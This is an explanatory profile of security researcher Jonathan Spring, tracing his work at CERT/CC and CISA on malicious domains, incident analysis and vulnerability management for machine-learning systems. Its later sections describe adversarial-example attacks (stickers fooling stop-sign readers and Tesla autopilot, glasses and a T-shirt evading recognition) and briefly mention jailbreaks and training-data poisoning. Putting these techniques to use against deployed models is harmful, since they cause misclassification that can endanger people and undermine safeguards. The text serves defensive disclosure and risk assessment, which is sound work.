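# Jonathan Spring: a career from CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon to CISA

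## Who is Jonathan Spring, and what posts has Spring held?

Jonathan "Jono" Spring is an American computer security researcher. He worked for more than a decade in the CERT Division of the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. In November 2022 he moved to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the US Department of Homeland Security that helps government and industry defend their computer systems. By November 2024 he was CISA's Deputy Chief AI Officer. An undated CISA staff biography, *Dr. Jonathan “Jono” Spring*, lists two textbooks and more than 50 publications.

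Spring's career matters to AI security mainly because of what he did before working on AI. People who defend ordinary software have spent decades working out how to take in reports of flaws, decide which are urgent and tell the public. Spring has worked on whether the same routines can work for flaws in machine-learning systems, first as a researcher and then at a government agency.

### From philosophy to CERT

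Spring earned his bachelor's and master's degrees at the University of Pittsburgh. The publisher's biography in Alibris' *Jonathan Spring* lists a bachelor's in philosophy and a master's in information security. The career listing in The Org's *Jonathan Spring* adds chemistry and mathematics to the bachelor's. He received the master's in 2010, according to LERSAIS's *SFS Grad Coauthors Textbook* (2014), a notice from the university's security education laboratory.

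The "SFS" in that notice is Scholarship for Service, a US government programme that pays for security students' education. In return, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Federal Cyber Service*, graduates must do civilian information security work for a government agency for as long as the scholarship lasted, with a minimum of one year. Spring held one of these scholarships, but it is not clear which job met the obligation.

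His start date at CERT is also slightly unclear. The biography on Alibris gives 2009, and The Org gives August 2010. The Org also lists an undated research assistantship at the Software Engineering Institute, which may explain the difference. A student finishing a master's in 2010 could well have been an assistant in 2009 and a full member of staff the next summer.

The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) is a federally funded research and development centre, an outside body that the US government pays to do long-term research. According to an SEI briefing, the Defense Department sponsors the institute, which dates from 1984, and Carnegie Mellon runs it. The institute's security arm, the CERT Division, includes the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which began in 1988 after the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disabled a good part of the early internet. CERT/CC gave the people running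 affected machines somewhere to call, which they had lacked during the Morris worm. Over time, much of its work shifted from responding to emergencies to dealing with the flaws that cause them.

### How a flaw becomes public

CERT/CC calls such a flaw a vulnerability, which it defines as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows an explicit or implicit security policy to be violated. The policy need not be written down. For example, a researcher might find that a home router lets anyone on the internet change its settings by sending it one oddly formed request. The owner never wrote a rule against strangers changing the settings, but everybody understands that rule to hold, and the flaw lets strangers break it.

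The researcher first reports the flaw privately to the router's maker. If the maker does not answer, or if a dozen other makers use the same faulty code, the researcher can go to CERT/CC, which contacts the companies, checks the report and tries to negotiate a disclosure date. At some point the flaw gets a CVE ID, a public identifier made up of the letters CVE, a year and a serial number. Many software companies can assign these identifiers for their own products, and CERT/CC can assign them too. The identifier lets the maker's security notice, the hospital's scanning tool and the government's warning all refer clearly to the same flaw.

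Then the maker releases a fix and the parties publish what they know, ideally on the same day. Security people call this compromise coordinated disclosure. If the researcher publishes at once, attackers learn of the flaw before owners can fix it, but if everyone keeps quiet, the maker has little reason to hurry. CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists, which gives the maker some time and a deadline.

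Vulnerability management is the name for all of this work, from finding flaws to responding to them. Spring came to it fairly late and spent his first years at CERT on other work.

### Network traffic and malicious domains

He began in the Network Situational Awareness group. "Situational awareness" is a military phrase. The journal editorial *On the Nature of Situational Awareness* explains it for networks roughly as knowing what your systems should be doing, tracking what they do, noticing when the two differ, and acting on the difference.

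The group mainly used a set of tools called SiLK. Infosecurity Magazine's *Daniel Ruef*, a profile of a CERT manager, lists SiLK among tools that collect, store and analyse traffic to find threats. SiLK works on network flows. A flow record is like a line on a telephone bill. It shows which two machines were in contact, when, and how much data passed, but not the content, so the records are small enough to keep for a very large network. The online bibliography *Jonathan M. Spring* includes a 2014 conference paper on SiLK. Its title describes the analysis as "unsampled", meaning that the tools keep every flow, while others keep only a fraction.

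Much of Spring's early research was about domain names, the readable addresses that the Domain Name System (DNS) translates into the numerical IP addresses of machines. Criminals use domain names to set up fake bank pages, spread malicious software and send commands to computers they have taken over. Defenders respond by blocking the names or getting them removed.

Spring, in *Modeling Malicious Domain Name Take-down Dynamics* (2013), asked whether removal could ever win. The starting point was a set of equations that the engineer Frederick Lanchester devised in 1916 for battles, in which each army shrinks in proportion to the size and effectiveness of the other. Domain names do not fit that picture. They don't shoot back at the people removing them, and criminals register new ones during the fight, so Spring borrowed a birth term from equations for predators and prey. In simplified notation,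 the number of active malicious domains x changes as

dx/dt = a·m + b·n − c·y

where m is the resources criminals have for keeping domains running, n is the stock of domains they have registered but not yet used, and y is the resources defenders put into removal. The factors a, b and c measure how effective each of these is. The number of malicious domains falls only while c·y is larger than a·m + b·n.

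Spring argues that defenders will struggle to keep that inequality true. Criminals can automate registration and upkeep, which raises a and b. A domain costs them close to nothing, since some services give names away and some registries let customers try a name for a few days before paying. Often they skip registration and break into somebody else's server. Earlier studies that Spring cites estimated that about 75% of phishing domains were on hacked servers around the start of 2008. The model also includes what criminals lose to fines and prison, which Spring set to zero for international crime because there was so little effective punishment. Spring concludes that removing names one at a time is "unsustainable", and that defenders would do better with limits on how many names one customer may register, watch lists drawn up in advance, and international legal cooperation.

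Spring did not estimate the model's factors from data, and acknowledged relying on "a large corpus of anecdotal evidence and reasoning" for the constraints. The weakest equation is the one for defenders' resources. As printed, it shows those resources falling as losses to crime rise, but Spring reasons in the accompanying text that people devote more resources to a bigger problem. The claim that cheap domains favour the attacker doesn't depend on that equation, but any forecast of how the contest unfolds would.

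Two years later, Spring and Leigh Metcalf, a colleague at CERT, published data on internet blocklists, which are lists of domains or IP addresses that network defenders refuse to connect to. *Blacklist Ecosystem Analysis* (2015) compared the contents of lists collected over 30 months, from January 2012 to June 2014, beginning with 25 lists and ending with 85. An earlier study of overlap had covered nine lists for seven days.

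The core of the method is counting how many lists each domain appeared on. Over the last 15 months, the 18 domain lists together held 30.8 million different domains, and 96% of those were on exactly one list. The 67 lists of IP addresses held 122 million addresses, of which 82% were on exactly one.

The paper addresses several obvious ways such a result could mislead. Two lists might be tracking the same criminal operation, one by its domains and the other by its machines. So Metcalf and Spring took 11 of the early lists and looked up every domain hosted at the listed addresses. They found about 212 million domains, 77% of which still traced back to a single list. Two lists can also seem to agree by accident, because different machines use the same IP address over time. To identify genuine duplication, Metcalf and Spring looked for pairs of lists in which one consistently published shared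 entries before the other. When they counted only the entries those pairs had in common as duplicates, 97% of domains and 95% of addresses came from a single source. This last test is less rigorous than it sounds, because they tightened its statistical threshold after seeing that nearly every pair passed the original one. They also call the results exploratory because there is only one set of blocklists in the world, so nobody can rerun the experiment.

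A single list supplied 24.1 million of the 30.8 million domains, so the 96% figure largely reflects that list. The finding is weaker without it but still holds, since by the paper's counts between 82% and 85% of the domains on the other 17 lists appeared on only one list.

Metcalf and Spring took the low overlap as fitting the earlier model, in which blocking never catches everything. It also fits other explanations, including the one they favour, that each list covers a particular kind of bad behaviour, detected with a particular method from a particular place on the network. Their practical advice holds either way. They advise defenders to get as many lists as they can evaluate, and not to rely on lists alone. They also advise researchers to stop testing new detection methods by comparing the results with a blocklist, because the lists overlap so little that an author could pick whichever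 one makes the method look best.

Spring also worked with Szurdi, Kocso and others on *The Long “Taile” of Typosquatting Domain Names* (2014), a study of people who register misspelt versions of website names to profit from typing errors. Earlier research had concentrated on misspellings of famous sites, and the team found signs that speculators were targeting little-known ones as well.

### Teaching, ICANN and conferences

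Spring also taught a graduate course in network security as adjunct faculty at the University of Pittsburgh, from January 2011 to December 2014 according to The Org. His first textbook, *Introduction to Information Security*, dates from this period. He wrote it with Timothy Shimeall, a Carnegie Mellon colleague who, according to The Portobello Bookshop's *Jonathan Spring*, had earlier been an associate professor at the Naval Postgraduate School in California. The book is organised by strategy, and LERSAIS says it is meant to show readers how to build overlapping defences, so that an attacker who gets past one still faces another. His second textbook, *Using Science in Cybersecurity*, written with Metcalf, was published in 2021.

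Spring's work on domain names led him to ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the internet's names and addresses. He was a research fellow with its Security and Stability Advisory Committee from 2014 to 2016. University of Twente's *Dr. ir. Raffaele Sommese appointed as a member* describes the committee as a group of volunteer specialists who write reports and advisories on threats to the naming and addressing system. ICANN's *Security and Stability Advisory Committee (SSAC) Member Appointments* (2021) records that the board appointed Spring a full member on 22 July 2021, for a term ending on 31 December 2024. The board cited his experience in incident response, network and DNS traffic analysis, and vulnerability management.

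By then Spring was a senior member of the technical staff at CERT, and the committee's disclosure rules required him to describe his job. ICANN's *Security and Stability Advisory Committee (SSAC)* (2021) lists his work as mostly internet security research and participation in standards bodies, with "some vulnerability coordination", so he had first-hand experience of handling reports.

He has also been program chair, in charge of choosing the papers, for FloCon and the New Security Paradigms Workshop. FloCon is an annual conference on defending networks by analysing large volumes of traffic, and Eventbrite's *The CERT Division at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute* calls it an "open forum for large-scale network defense analytics". The New Security Paradigms Workshop is small and prefers papers that challenge the field's assumptions. CISA gives no years for either role. Spring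 published at the workshop in 2017, 2019 and 2020, and the 2020 paper was about managing vulnerabilities in AI systems.

### The doctorate and CISA

Spring earned a doctorate in computer science from University College London with a 2019 thesis on how people make decisions while responding to security incidents. The Org lists him in the CERT post continuously from 2010 to 2022, so he seems to have kept it while doing the degree.

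Spring moved to CISA in November 2022 as a cybersecurity specialist and worked in its Vulnerability Management Office. Congress created CISA in 2018 out of an older part of the Department of Homeland Security. The agency defends the networks of civilian federal agencies and advises the operators of power grids, hospitals, water systems and other critical infrastructure, most of whom it cannot command. It has funded the programme behind CVE IDs, and it keeps a public catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have already used.

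Neither CISA nor The Org gives a reason for the move. Spring's old and new employers already had a connection, though, because Homeland Security had funded the blocklist study seven years earlier.

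## What did the UCL doctorate say about how security analysts reason?

After somebody breaks into a computer system, incident analysts collect evidence, work out what happened and report it to the people who must repair the damage. In his thesis, Spring asked which heuristics, or rules of thumb, an analyst should use to analyse attacks and build up general knowledge, and whether a formal logic could support that reasoning. He concluded that good analysts reason much as biologists do when they explain how a cell works. He also defined such a logic and translated a standard model of attacks into it, but he left any automated tool to future work.

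David Pym and Phyllis Illari, both at University College London, shaped this work. Pym is a professor of logic and information security, and his CV lists Spring among his graduated doctoral students (Pym, 2025). Illari, a philosopher of science, wrote several papers with Spring.

In *Review of Human Decision-making during Incident Analysis*, Spring and Illari (2019) reviewed the advice already available to analysts. They read standards from internet and industry bodies, as well as material from the US intelligence community and FIRST, the global association of incident response teams. They chose standards over academic journals because academics don't respond to incidents, and the people who do are often bound by confidentiality agreements. One of the two had six years' experience working with responders at a research centre, and this must be Spring, who worked at CERT.

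Spring and Illari found plenty of advice on which questions to ask and how to answer each one, but little on which to take first when time is short, or on how to interpret the answers and generalise from them. Standards describe what a competent analyst should do, though, and the study did not measure how many analysts do it. The journal version was published in 2021.

### Can security be a science?

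Generalising was already contentious. In 2010 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, reported that cybersecurity has no "laws of nature" like those of physics. Others went further and denied that the field was a science at all. *Practicing a Science of Security* (2017), which Spring and Pym wrote with Tyler Moore of the University of Tulsa, answers five common arguments for that view. Moore had worked on the economics of security.

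They trace most of the complaints to logical empiricism, a school of philosophy that began in Vienna between the wars. On that view, scientists state universal laws, deduce what should follow and check it against observation. By 1970 philosophers had criticised the view so heavily that little of it survived intact.

Spring and colleagues argue that a science needs structured observation, which includes case studies and field data as well as experiments. They are replying to the complaint that security researchers cannot run proper experiments, and they point out that meteorologists cannot make hurricanes either. Their example is research on passwords. Researchers have interviewed people about how they choose passwords, analysed hundreds of thousands of leaked ones, and tested the meters that rate a new password's strength. One meter led people to choose stronger passwords in the laboratory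 but made no discernible difference in a field trial on a low-value account.

Critics also say that nobody can reproduce security results. Spring and colleagues distinguish eight things that "reproduce" could mean. For a rule that detects intrusions, a researcher might replay the same recorded traffic through the same system, rewrite the rule for different software, or see whether another kind of evidence supports the same conclusion. Every science struggles to meet all eight standards at once, though Spring and colleagues concede that findings in security are often fragile.

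JASON had called a common language the most important thing the field lacked. Spring and colleagues answer that physics has no common language either. Its theorists and experimenters use different jargons and have worked out just enough shared vocabulary to exchange results.

They answer the complaint that security is "just" engineering by arguing that engineers look ahead to something they want to build, while scientists generalise from observations, and that people in security do both. They call this distinction tentative, and a critic who draws the line elsewhere need not accept their conclusion.

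The remaining complaint, from JASON, is that security has no laws. Biology has very few laws, but biologists still explain things by describing mechanisms. Spring made that idea the centre of the thesis.

The paper also responds to two security researchers, Herley and van Oorschot, who had argued that the field neglects lessons long established in other sciences, such as trying to refute a claim instead of confirming it. Spring and his colleagues accept many of their recommendations, but object that refutation in the strict sense works only on universal logical statements, which are rare in security. This objection seems too hasty, because a field trial can also count against a claim that isn't universal. One did so for the claim that a password meter makes people choose stronger passwords.

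Spring and colleagues are also inconsistent about how much they have shown. In some places they write that security is already a science, and in others that answering bad objections does not prove that it is one. Their better suggestion is to stop arguing over the label and ask why security research so often gives unsatisfactory results.

### Mechanisms instead of laws

In philosophy of science, a mechanism is a set of parts and activities organised so that they produce a phenomenon. In *Building General Knowledge of Mechanisms in Information Security*, Spring and Illari (2018) took this definition from a book Illari had edited with the philosopher Stuart Glennan.

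Their main biological example is how living things make proteins. A cell with a nucleus copies DNA into a messenger molecule, which travels to ribosomes, the structures that build the protein. Cells without a nucleus do it slightly differently. HIV stores its genes as RNA, converts them to DNA and inserts that DNA into the host's genes. No law covers all three, so students of biochemistry learn the standard cases and then the exceptions. Each case is a schema, a description of a mechanism with the particulars left blank so that it fits many cells. Spring and Illari argue that general knowledge in biology largely consists of clusters of related schemas, and that security can build knowledge in the same way.

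Security is harder in some respects. Software can change its behaviour while someone is studying it, attackers read what defenders publish, and defenders have good reasons to keep secrets from one another. Spring and Illari illustrate the first two problems with an example. Analysts run suspicious programs in a sealed environment to see what they do, so criminals made theirs wait two minutes before acting. When analysts learned to wait, the criminals raised the delay to an hour. Analysts then moved the computer's clock forward, so the criminals had their programs count to a trillion instead. Analysts eventually recognised this trick too, because no innocent program starts up and just counts.

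The solution is to look for what attackers cannot easily change, and to publish only what attackers already know. For example, a thief who wants to infect ordinary people's computers can keep rewriting the software, but still has to reach people through email and the web because that is where they are.

### One infection, step by step

The intrusion kill chain is a schema of this kind. Researchers at Lockheed Martin, the US defence contractor, published it in 2011 after eight years of investigating attacks on the company. It divides an attack on one computer into seven steps:

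1. Reconnaissance: the attacker gathers details about the target.
2. Weaponisation: the attacker makes a malicious file to suit it.
3. Delivery: the attacker sends the file, usually by email, web traffic or USB drive.
4. Exploitation: the file opens and tries to take over the computer.
5. Installation: the attacker adds software in order to stay there unnoticed.
6. Command and control: the software and the attacker exchange reports and orders.
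7. Actions on objectives: the attacker steals the files, corrupts the data, or starts again from a computer that the defenders still trust.

Spring and Hatleback (2017) argued for treating the kill chain as a mechanism in *Thinking about intrusion kill chains as mechanisms*. Eric Hatleback and Spring had already written about mechanisms in computing in 2014.

An analyst might find GameOver Zeus on a computer in a company's accounts department. GameOver Zeus was a criminal network, named after its malicious software, that stole from people's bank accounts. The software is already installed, so the analyst starts at step five and reasons backward and forward from there.

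The malware must have reached the computer somehow. Britain's National Crime Agency had worked out how the gang ran its business, which included paying specialists to find victims through spam and hacked websites, so the analyst has two likely routes to check. The analyst finds no evidence in the mail logs, but the browser history includes a visit to a hacked site minutes before the infection. This suggests a drive-by download, in which opening a page is enough to let malicious code onto the computer.

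A drive-by download is a smaller schema with its own blanks, such as the page's address and the script it ran. *Security intrusions as mechanisms* (2017), a post about Spring and Hatleback's paper on the UCL blog Bentham's Gaze, explains that an analyst can use the schema to work out what types of network address to look for. Once the analyst has the addresses, the company can block them. If the analyst also learns which vulnerability the script used, they can limit the search for other infected machines to those running the vulnerable version.

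In the other direction, the software has to contact its controllers. The analyst looks for that traffic and finds two more computers contacting the same address. Because this gang was after bank logins, the company also knows to call its bank.

### Putting the reasoning into logic

For the formal half of the thesis, Spring adapted Separation Logic, which computer scientists use to prove that programs behave as intended. Its basic statement has the form

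{P} C {Q}

which means that if P is true before the command C runs, Q is true afterwards. The logic adds a special "and". P ∗ R means that the computer's memory divides into two parts that don't overlap, with P true of one and R true of the other. If {P} C {Q} holds, and C changes nothing that R depends on, then {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R} holds too. This makes it practical to check a very large program, because one can prove something about a small piece and know that the rest stays as it was. Pym's earlier research on what logicians call bunched logic provided the basis for it.

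Spring and Pym (2018), in *Towards Scientific Incident Response*, put this notation to a different use. An analyst mostly reasons by abduction, the philosopher Charles Peirce's word for forming a hypothesis that would explain the evidence. Spring and Pym therefore treat a statement like {P} C {Q} as a hypothesis that later evidence can overturn. In loose notation, the analyst's guess about the accounts computer might be

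{browser has the vulnerability ∗ page carries the script} visit {attacker's code runs}

If the company turns out to have fixed the browser a week earlier, the condition on the left fails and the analyst needs another explanation.

Spring and Pym expected the logic to let organisations compare how their analysts reason without revealing sensitive details of their systems, and thought software might eventually help with some of the decisions. In the thesis, Spring translated the kill chain into the logic as a proof of concept. This showed that the logic can express it, but not whether using the logic would help an analyst find an intruder sooner, or whether anyone would stop to write out hypotheses in it during an attack.

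### Does it help analysts?

According to the post on Bentham's Gaze, good investigators already look for mechanisms, but nobody has properly described what they do, which makes it hard to teach newcomers. Spring and Hatleback did not claim to have discovered a new way to investigate.

One could test that claim by training some new analysts with schemas and others without, then giving both groups the same incidents. There seems to be no such published trial. Spring and Illari worked from three case studies: the National Crime Agency's model of the gang's business, the kill chain, and the analysis of malicious software. Their best practical evidence is the operation against GameOver Zeus, in which the authorities used deception against the criminals' communications and seized important computers in 11 countries at once. Spring and Illari take its success as a sign that investigators had built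 general knowledge they could share. That is plausible, but the investigators had no help from the philosophy of mechanisms. The operation supports the account as a description of good work, but it is little evidence that learning the account makes anyone's work better.

A common complaint about the kill chain is that it is too abstract to detect anything. Even a small network handles billions of decisions a minute, so computers have to do the detecting, and they need exact patterns to match. Spring and Illari accept this limitation because attackers cannot easily evade such an abstract model. They also admit that the chain is a "tricky case" of a mechanism, because it lists activities and leaves out most of the parts that perform them.

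Muller (2024), in *Cybersecurity in practice*, criticises the kill chain on different grounds, as a ready-made framework that shapes what practitioners do and what they come to see as a threat. Muller is criticising the chain and its widespread use, not Spring's account of it, but this matters for anyone who reasons by filling in a schema. An employee who copies files with a legitimate password doesn't need to deliver or install anything, so an analyst who expects seven steps could waste days looking for the missing ones.

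Spring's most direct attempt at teaching was his second textbook, *Using Science in Cybersecurity*, written with Metcalf. The publisher says the book offers practical tools, extensive examples and attention to uncertain data because many publications call for scientific principles in security but hardly any explain how to apply them.

Spring and Illari also found that the standards lack advice on what to do first, and the mechanism account helps less with this gap. The analyst in the accounts department can use the kill chain to infer that something delivered the software and that its owners want the company's money, but not to decide whether to trace the website or call the bank first.

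## How did work at CERT/CC lead to AI security?

Spring came to AI security by advising buyers. By 2019 machine learning was becoming popular in security products, and Spring, Fallon and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning in Cybersecurity*, gave managers seven questions to ask before using it. By machine learning they meant statistical tools that find patterns in data, such as a program that learns from old emails which new ones are spam. In short form, the questions are:

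1. What problem do you want to solve?
2. What information would help?
3. How will the tool use it to help you?
4. How will you protect the tool from attack?
5. How will you find and limit unintended effects?
6. Can you evaluate the tool properly, allowing for errors?
7. What could you use instead?

Managers should answer the first and last themselves and put the other five to the supplier.

Much of the advice is to avoid asking for the impossible. "Find unusual behavior" is a poor goal because unusual behavior often breaks no rule. Nor can a tool determine in general whether a program is malicious, because that depends on the security policy of whoever is running it. Suppliers should also explain their tools in terms the buyer can use. Spring and colleagues compare most research on explainable AI to asking why a mechanic replaced a part and hearing from a doctor that the mechanic's brain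 scan looks healthy, which may be true but doesn't explain the repair.

For the sixth question they work through an example. Suppose one item in 10,000 is malicious, and a tool is right 99% of the time about malicious and benign items alike. A million items would give these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Benign | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

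About 99% of the alarms are false because benign items far outnumber malicious ones. If one item in 100 were malicious, half of the same tool's alarms would be right. People who get a hundred false alarms for every real one tend to ignore them all, so a manager needs to know how rare attacks are as well as how accurate the tool is.

Spring kept working on the fourth question, about protecting the tool. Researchers had shown that a specially designed sticker on a stop sign could make a model of the kind used in self-driving cars read the sign as a 45-mile-per-hour speed limit. Security tools constantly have to process input from attackers. Spring and colleagues accept that no defence is certain, but they expect a supplier to explain how the tool resists known attacks, during training and in use, and how anyone would notice an attack that succeeded. The study of such attacks and defences is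 called adversarial machine learning.

### A vulnerability in a training method

On 19 March 2020, CERT/CC published VU#425163, a vulnerability note by Spring, Allen Householder, Nathan VanHoudnos and Oren Wright. It concerned gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, whereas CERT/CC's notes usually concern flaws in products.

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers. Gradient descent starts with poor values, measures how wrong the network's answers are, shifts each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. Let x be an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, y its label, and f(θ̂, x) the network's answer, where θ̂ stands for the numbers that training settled on. In slightly simplified notation, an attacker can find another input x′ such that

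|x′ − x| < ε, but f(θ̂, x′) = y′

where ε is small and y′ is whatever label the attacker wants. One way to find x′ is to turn the training method around. The attacker leaves the network's numbers alone and shifts the pixels, a little at a time, until the answer becomes y′. In the cases CERT/CC knew of, this took between seconds and weeks of ordinary computing time.

The note describes ε as "arbitrary", which is too strong if taken literally. A neural network's output normally changes continuously with its input, so unless x lies exactly on the border between two labels, some changes are too small to change the label. The practical claim is that changes people would not notice or would ignore are often enough to fool the network.

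CERT/CC gives three examples of attacks on AI systems. An attacker who can choose an audio clip can also choose how a speech recognition system transcribes it. Someone wearing specially made glasses frames can make a facial recognition system identify them as a chosen person. In March 2019, researchers showed on a closed road that stickers on the road surface could make a Tesla on autopilot change lanes. In January 2020, others demonstrated similar attacks with projected images.

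CERT/CC knew of no practical fix. It recommended adversarial training, or including manipulated examples in the training data, which makes attacks much harder but does not guarantee protection. It also recommended surrounding the model with other protections, as with any software, and referred readers to the 2019 guide. It warned that cleaning up the input before the model processes it, or hiding the information attackers use to calculate their changes, fails against an attacker who knows about the defence.

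### What if these flaws got CVE IDs?

VU#425163 had a CERT/CC number but no CVE ID, and much of the security world relies on CVE IDs. When US government rules require agencies to patch all "known" vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean listed in the National Vulnerability Database, which lists only flaws with CVE IDs. Many commercial scanning tools also depend on CVE IDs.

In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2020), Spring, April Galyardt, Householder and VanHoudnos, all at the Software Engineering Institute, asked what would happen if machine-learning flaws got CVE IDs. They did not mean ordinary programming mistakes in machine-learning software, which already got them.

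Their first thought experiment gives an ID to an algorithm, with VU#425163 as the test case. This had a precedent, because the weakness in MD5, a method for computing digital fingerprints of files, had a CVE ID from 2004. Finding flaws would be easy, since researchers had published more than 1,900 papers on adversarial examples since 2014, but almost every later step would be difficult. CERT/CC could not warn the affected companies, because nobody had a list of which products used which algorithms. Researchers would wonder why a problem they had discussed for years needed an identifier now. They were also used to publishing without warning anyone, which conflicts with coordinated disclosure.

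The people running the systems would have trouble too. A scanner can recognise a vulnerable web server by its version number, but products rarely come with details of how their makers trained them. An owner who identified a vulnerable system would have no patch to install and could only add protections or decide whether the system was worth the risk. Spring and colleagues still saw some value in an ID because it might get researchers and security staff to talk to each other.

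They then checked the CVE rules and found that VU#425163 seemed to qualify for an ID. When many products share a flawed specification, the number of IDs depends on whether anyone can use the specification safely. If so, each product that implements it unsafely needs its own ID. Computer arithmetic with decimals is an example, since it has known errors and known ways to avoid them. Nobody knew a secure way to train a model by gradient descent, so under the rules a single ID would cover all the affected products.

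Several CERT/CC analysts disagreed in discussions about this. They thought VU#425163 was a category of weakness that belonged in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which catalogues types of mistake rather than individual flaws. No one is responsible for gradient descent in the way that a standards body is responsible for MD5, and attackers cannot reach every model trained with it. Many organisations also require staff to fix anything with a CVE ID promptly, which they could not do here.

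The last point seems the most serious, because a deadline for fixing something that can't be fixed would push organisations either to switch off useful systems or to get used to missing deadlines. Spring and his colleagues were unsure whether the rules or the analysts' intuitions should change, and they left the disagreement open.

### A T-shirt that hides its wearer

The second thought experiment assigns the ID to a trained model instead. Other researchers had designed a T-shirt pattern that stopped two popular image-recognition models from detecting the person wearing it. Spring and colleagues called their imaginary ID "CVE-tee".

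A trained model is easier to treat as a product because it is a file with a version and may stay in use for years. Advice about it can also be more specific. For example, a site that uses one of these models to detect intruders could require uniforms, or switch to infrared cameras, because a heat pattern is harder to make than a printed shirt.

Every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences, so every released model would have open CVE IDs. Researchers might see an ID as a criticism of their work and stop sharing models. Spring and colleagues expected at most several hundred new IDs a year, compared with about 20,000 for all software in 2019. That estimate is hard to reconcile with an ID for every released model.

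### Why the flaw scored 10 out of 10

Security teams also need to know how urgent a flaw is, and many look to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates technical severity from 0 to 10. In VU#425163 CERT/CC had left every CVSS metric blank. The 2020 paper fills them in, following the standard's instruction to assume a reasonable worst case:

| Metric | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
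| Attack vector | Network | An attacker could cause the error remotely |
| Attack complexity | Low | Attackers can automate it |
| Privileges required | None | An attacker can submit inputs without logging in |
| User interaction | None | The victim need not do anything |
| Scope | Changed | Fooling the model changes what the car or robot around it does |
| Confidentiality | None | Left out, for the sake of argument |
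| Integrity | High | The model gives wrong answers |
| Availability | High | The car could crash |

The CVSS formula turns these values into about 10.4, which it caps at the maximum of 10.0.

The car accounts for much of that. For an app that sorts holiday photos, an analyst could leave scope unchanged and set availability to none, and the formula would give a score of 7.5. An algorithm has no single use, so it is hard to say which worst case is reasonable.

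Spring and colleagues suspect a problem with CVSS, because people had already complained that it suits industrial controls, medical devices and robots poorly. They allow that the flaw may really be as bad as the score suggests. They did not test their hypothesis about CVSS, but the gap between the car and the photo app gives it some support.

### Decisions instead of scores

Spring had already proposed an alternative, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (2019), written with Eric Hatleback, Householder, Art Manion and Deana Shick. They argued that people responding to a vulnerability need to decide what to do, and that a severity score doesn't give them that decision.

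The scores are also less precise than they look. CVSS scores of 9.0 and above are labeled "critical", but the system's designers intended scores to be accurate only to within half a point, so a vulnerability scored 8.9 could easily be critical too. In practice, people's scores are off by about 1.5 to 2.5 points, so any score in the medium range, from 4.0 to 6.9, could belong in a different category.

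SSVC replaces the score with a decision tree, with different trees for companies that write patches and organisations that install them. Each tree ends in one of four outcomes: "defer" (do nothing for now), "scheduled" (wait for regular maintenance), "out-of-band" (act sooner than usual), or "immediate" (put everything available into it). In the pilot test described in CERT/CC's *Evaluation of Draft Trees*, analysts started at the root, then chose the branch that fitted and wrote down their evidence at each step until they reached an outcome.

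A carmaker could use SSVC on the road stickers roughly as follows:

- **Exploitation.** Researchers have demonstrated the attack, but suppose there is no reliable evidence of anybody using it in earnest. The answer is "proof of concept".
- **Utility to the attacker.** Somebody has to go out and put stickers on a road, and each success affects only the cars passing over them. The answer is "laborious".
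- **Technical impact.** The attacker can move the car sideways but does not control its software. The answer is "partial".
- **Safety impact.** People could be badly hurt, so the answer is near the top of the scale.

The carmaker and the maker of the photo app can reasonably make different decisions about the same flaw. The carmaker might end that branch with "out-of-band", which means its engineers would leave other projects to work on a fix. The app maker might end it with "defer", because nobody's safety is at stake.

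This method uses Spring's doctoral work. To judge utility, analysts ask whether an attacker can automate the first four steps of the kill chain. The test for whether software is part of a larger system, such as a car, comes from Spring's paper with Illari on mechanisms.

Spring and colleagues offered SSVC as a hypothesis and asked others to test it. They also claim that it avoids the fuzziness of CVSS, which seems optimistic, because two analysts can disagree about whether a harm is "minor" or "major" and reach different outcomes. The analysts will have written down their evidence, though, so they can find where they disagreed. In their 2020 paper, Spring and colleagues say SSVC would adapt to machine learning more easily than CVSS, but they don't try it. Spring, Householder and colleagues (2021) presented a second version in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*, and CISA has its own decision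 tree.

### Telling users as well as makers

Lohn and Hoffman (2022), two researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, took up the problem of disclosure in *Securing AI*. They thank Spring for feedback and reach a similar view of how hard these flaws are to fix. They describe a competition to protect image classifiers in which the winning entry reduced accuracy from 79% to 62% and needed extra training on more than a billion images, yet attacks on it still worked more than half the time. OpenAI once found a bug affecting its GPT-3 language model and did not fix it because retraining would have cost an estimated $4.6 million.

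Lohn and Hoffman argue that if the maker may never produce a patch, disclosure should do more to inform users, who have to decide whether to accept the risk. They also point out that many systems adapt to their users. A trick that fools one person's phone may not fool another's, so a version number may not show who is vulnerable. This is a problem for CVE-tee, which assumes that people use the same model.

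Lohn and Hoffman wanted researchers to publish more working attacks so that security teams could test their own systems. They considered this less risky than publishing attacks on ordinary software, because attacks on machine learning were unreliable outside the laboratory. For example, a painted pattern might hide a missile launcher in most frames of a video but fail in one. Their argument is weaker for language models connected to other software, because an attacker may need to succeed only once.

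### Which AI flaws get CVE IDs now?

The organisations that assign CVE IDs have mostly settled on assigning them to the software around a model, rather than to the algorithm or the model itself. In October 2025 the CVE Board (2025) discussed a draft playbook in which its AI working group wrote that most problems arise in applications that use models. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* compares a model to a database. If a poorly secured website lets strangers query its database, the flaw is in the website. NVIDIA allows one possible exception, a model that somebody deliberately poisoned during training, because the damage is then specific to that model's file.

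OpenAI (2025) has a narrower policy for its own products. It generally assigns IDs to flaws in software it distributes, but not to flaws on its own servers. The policy excludes hallucinations and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules), which OpenAI asks people to report separately.

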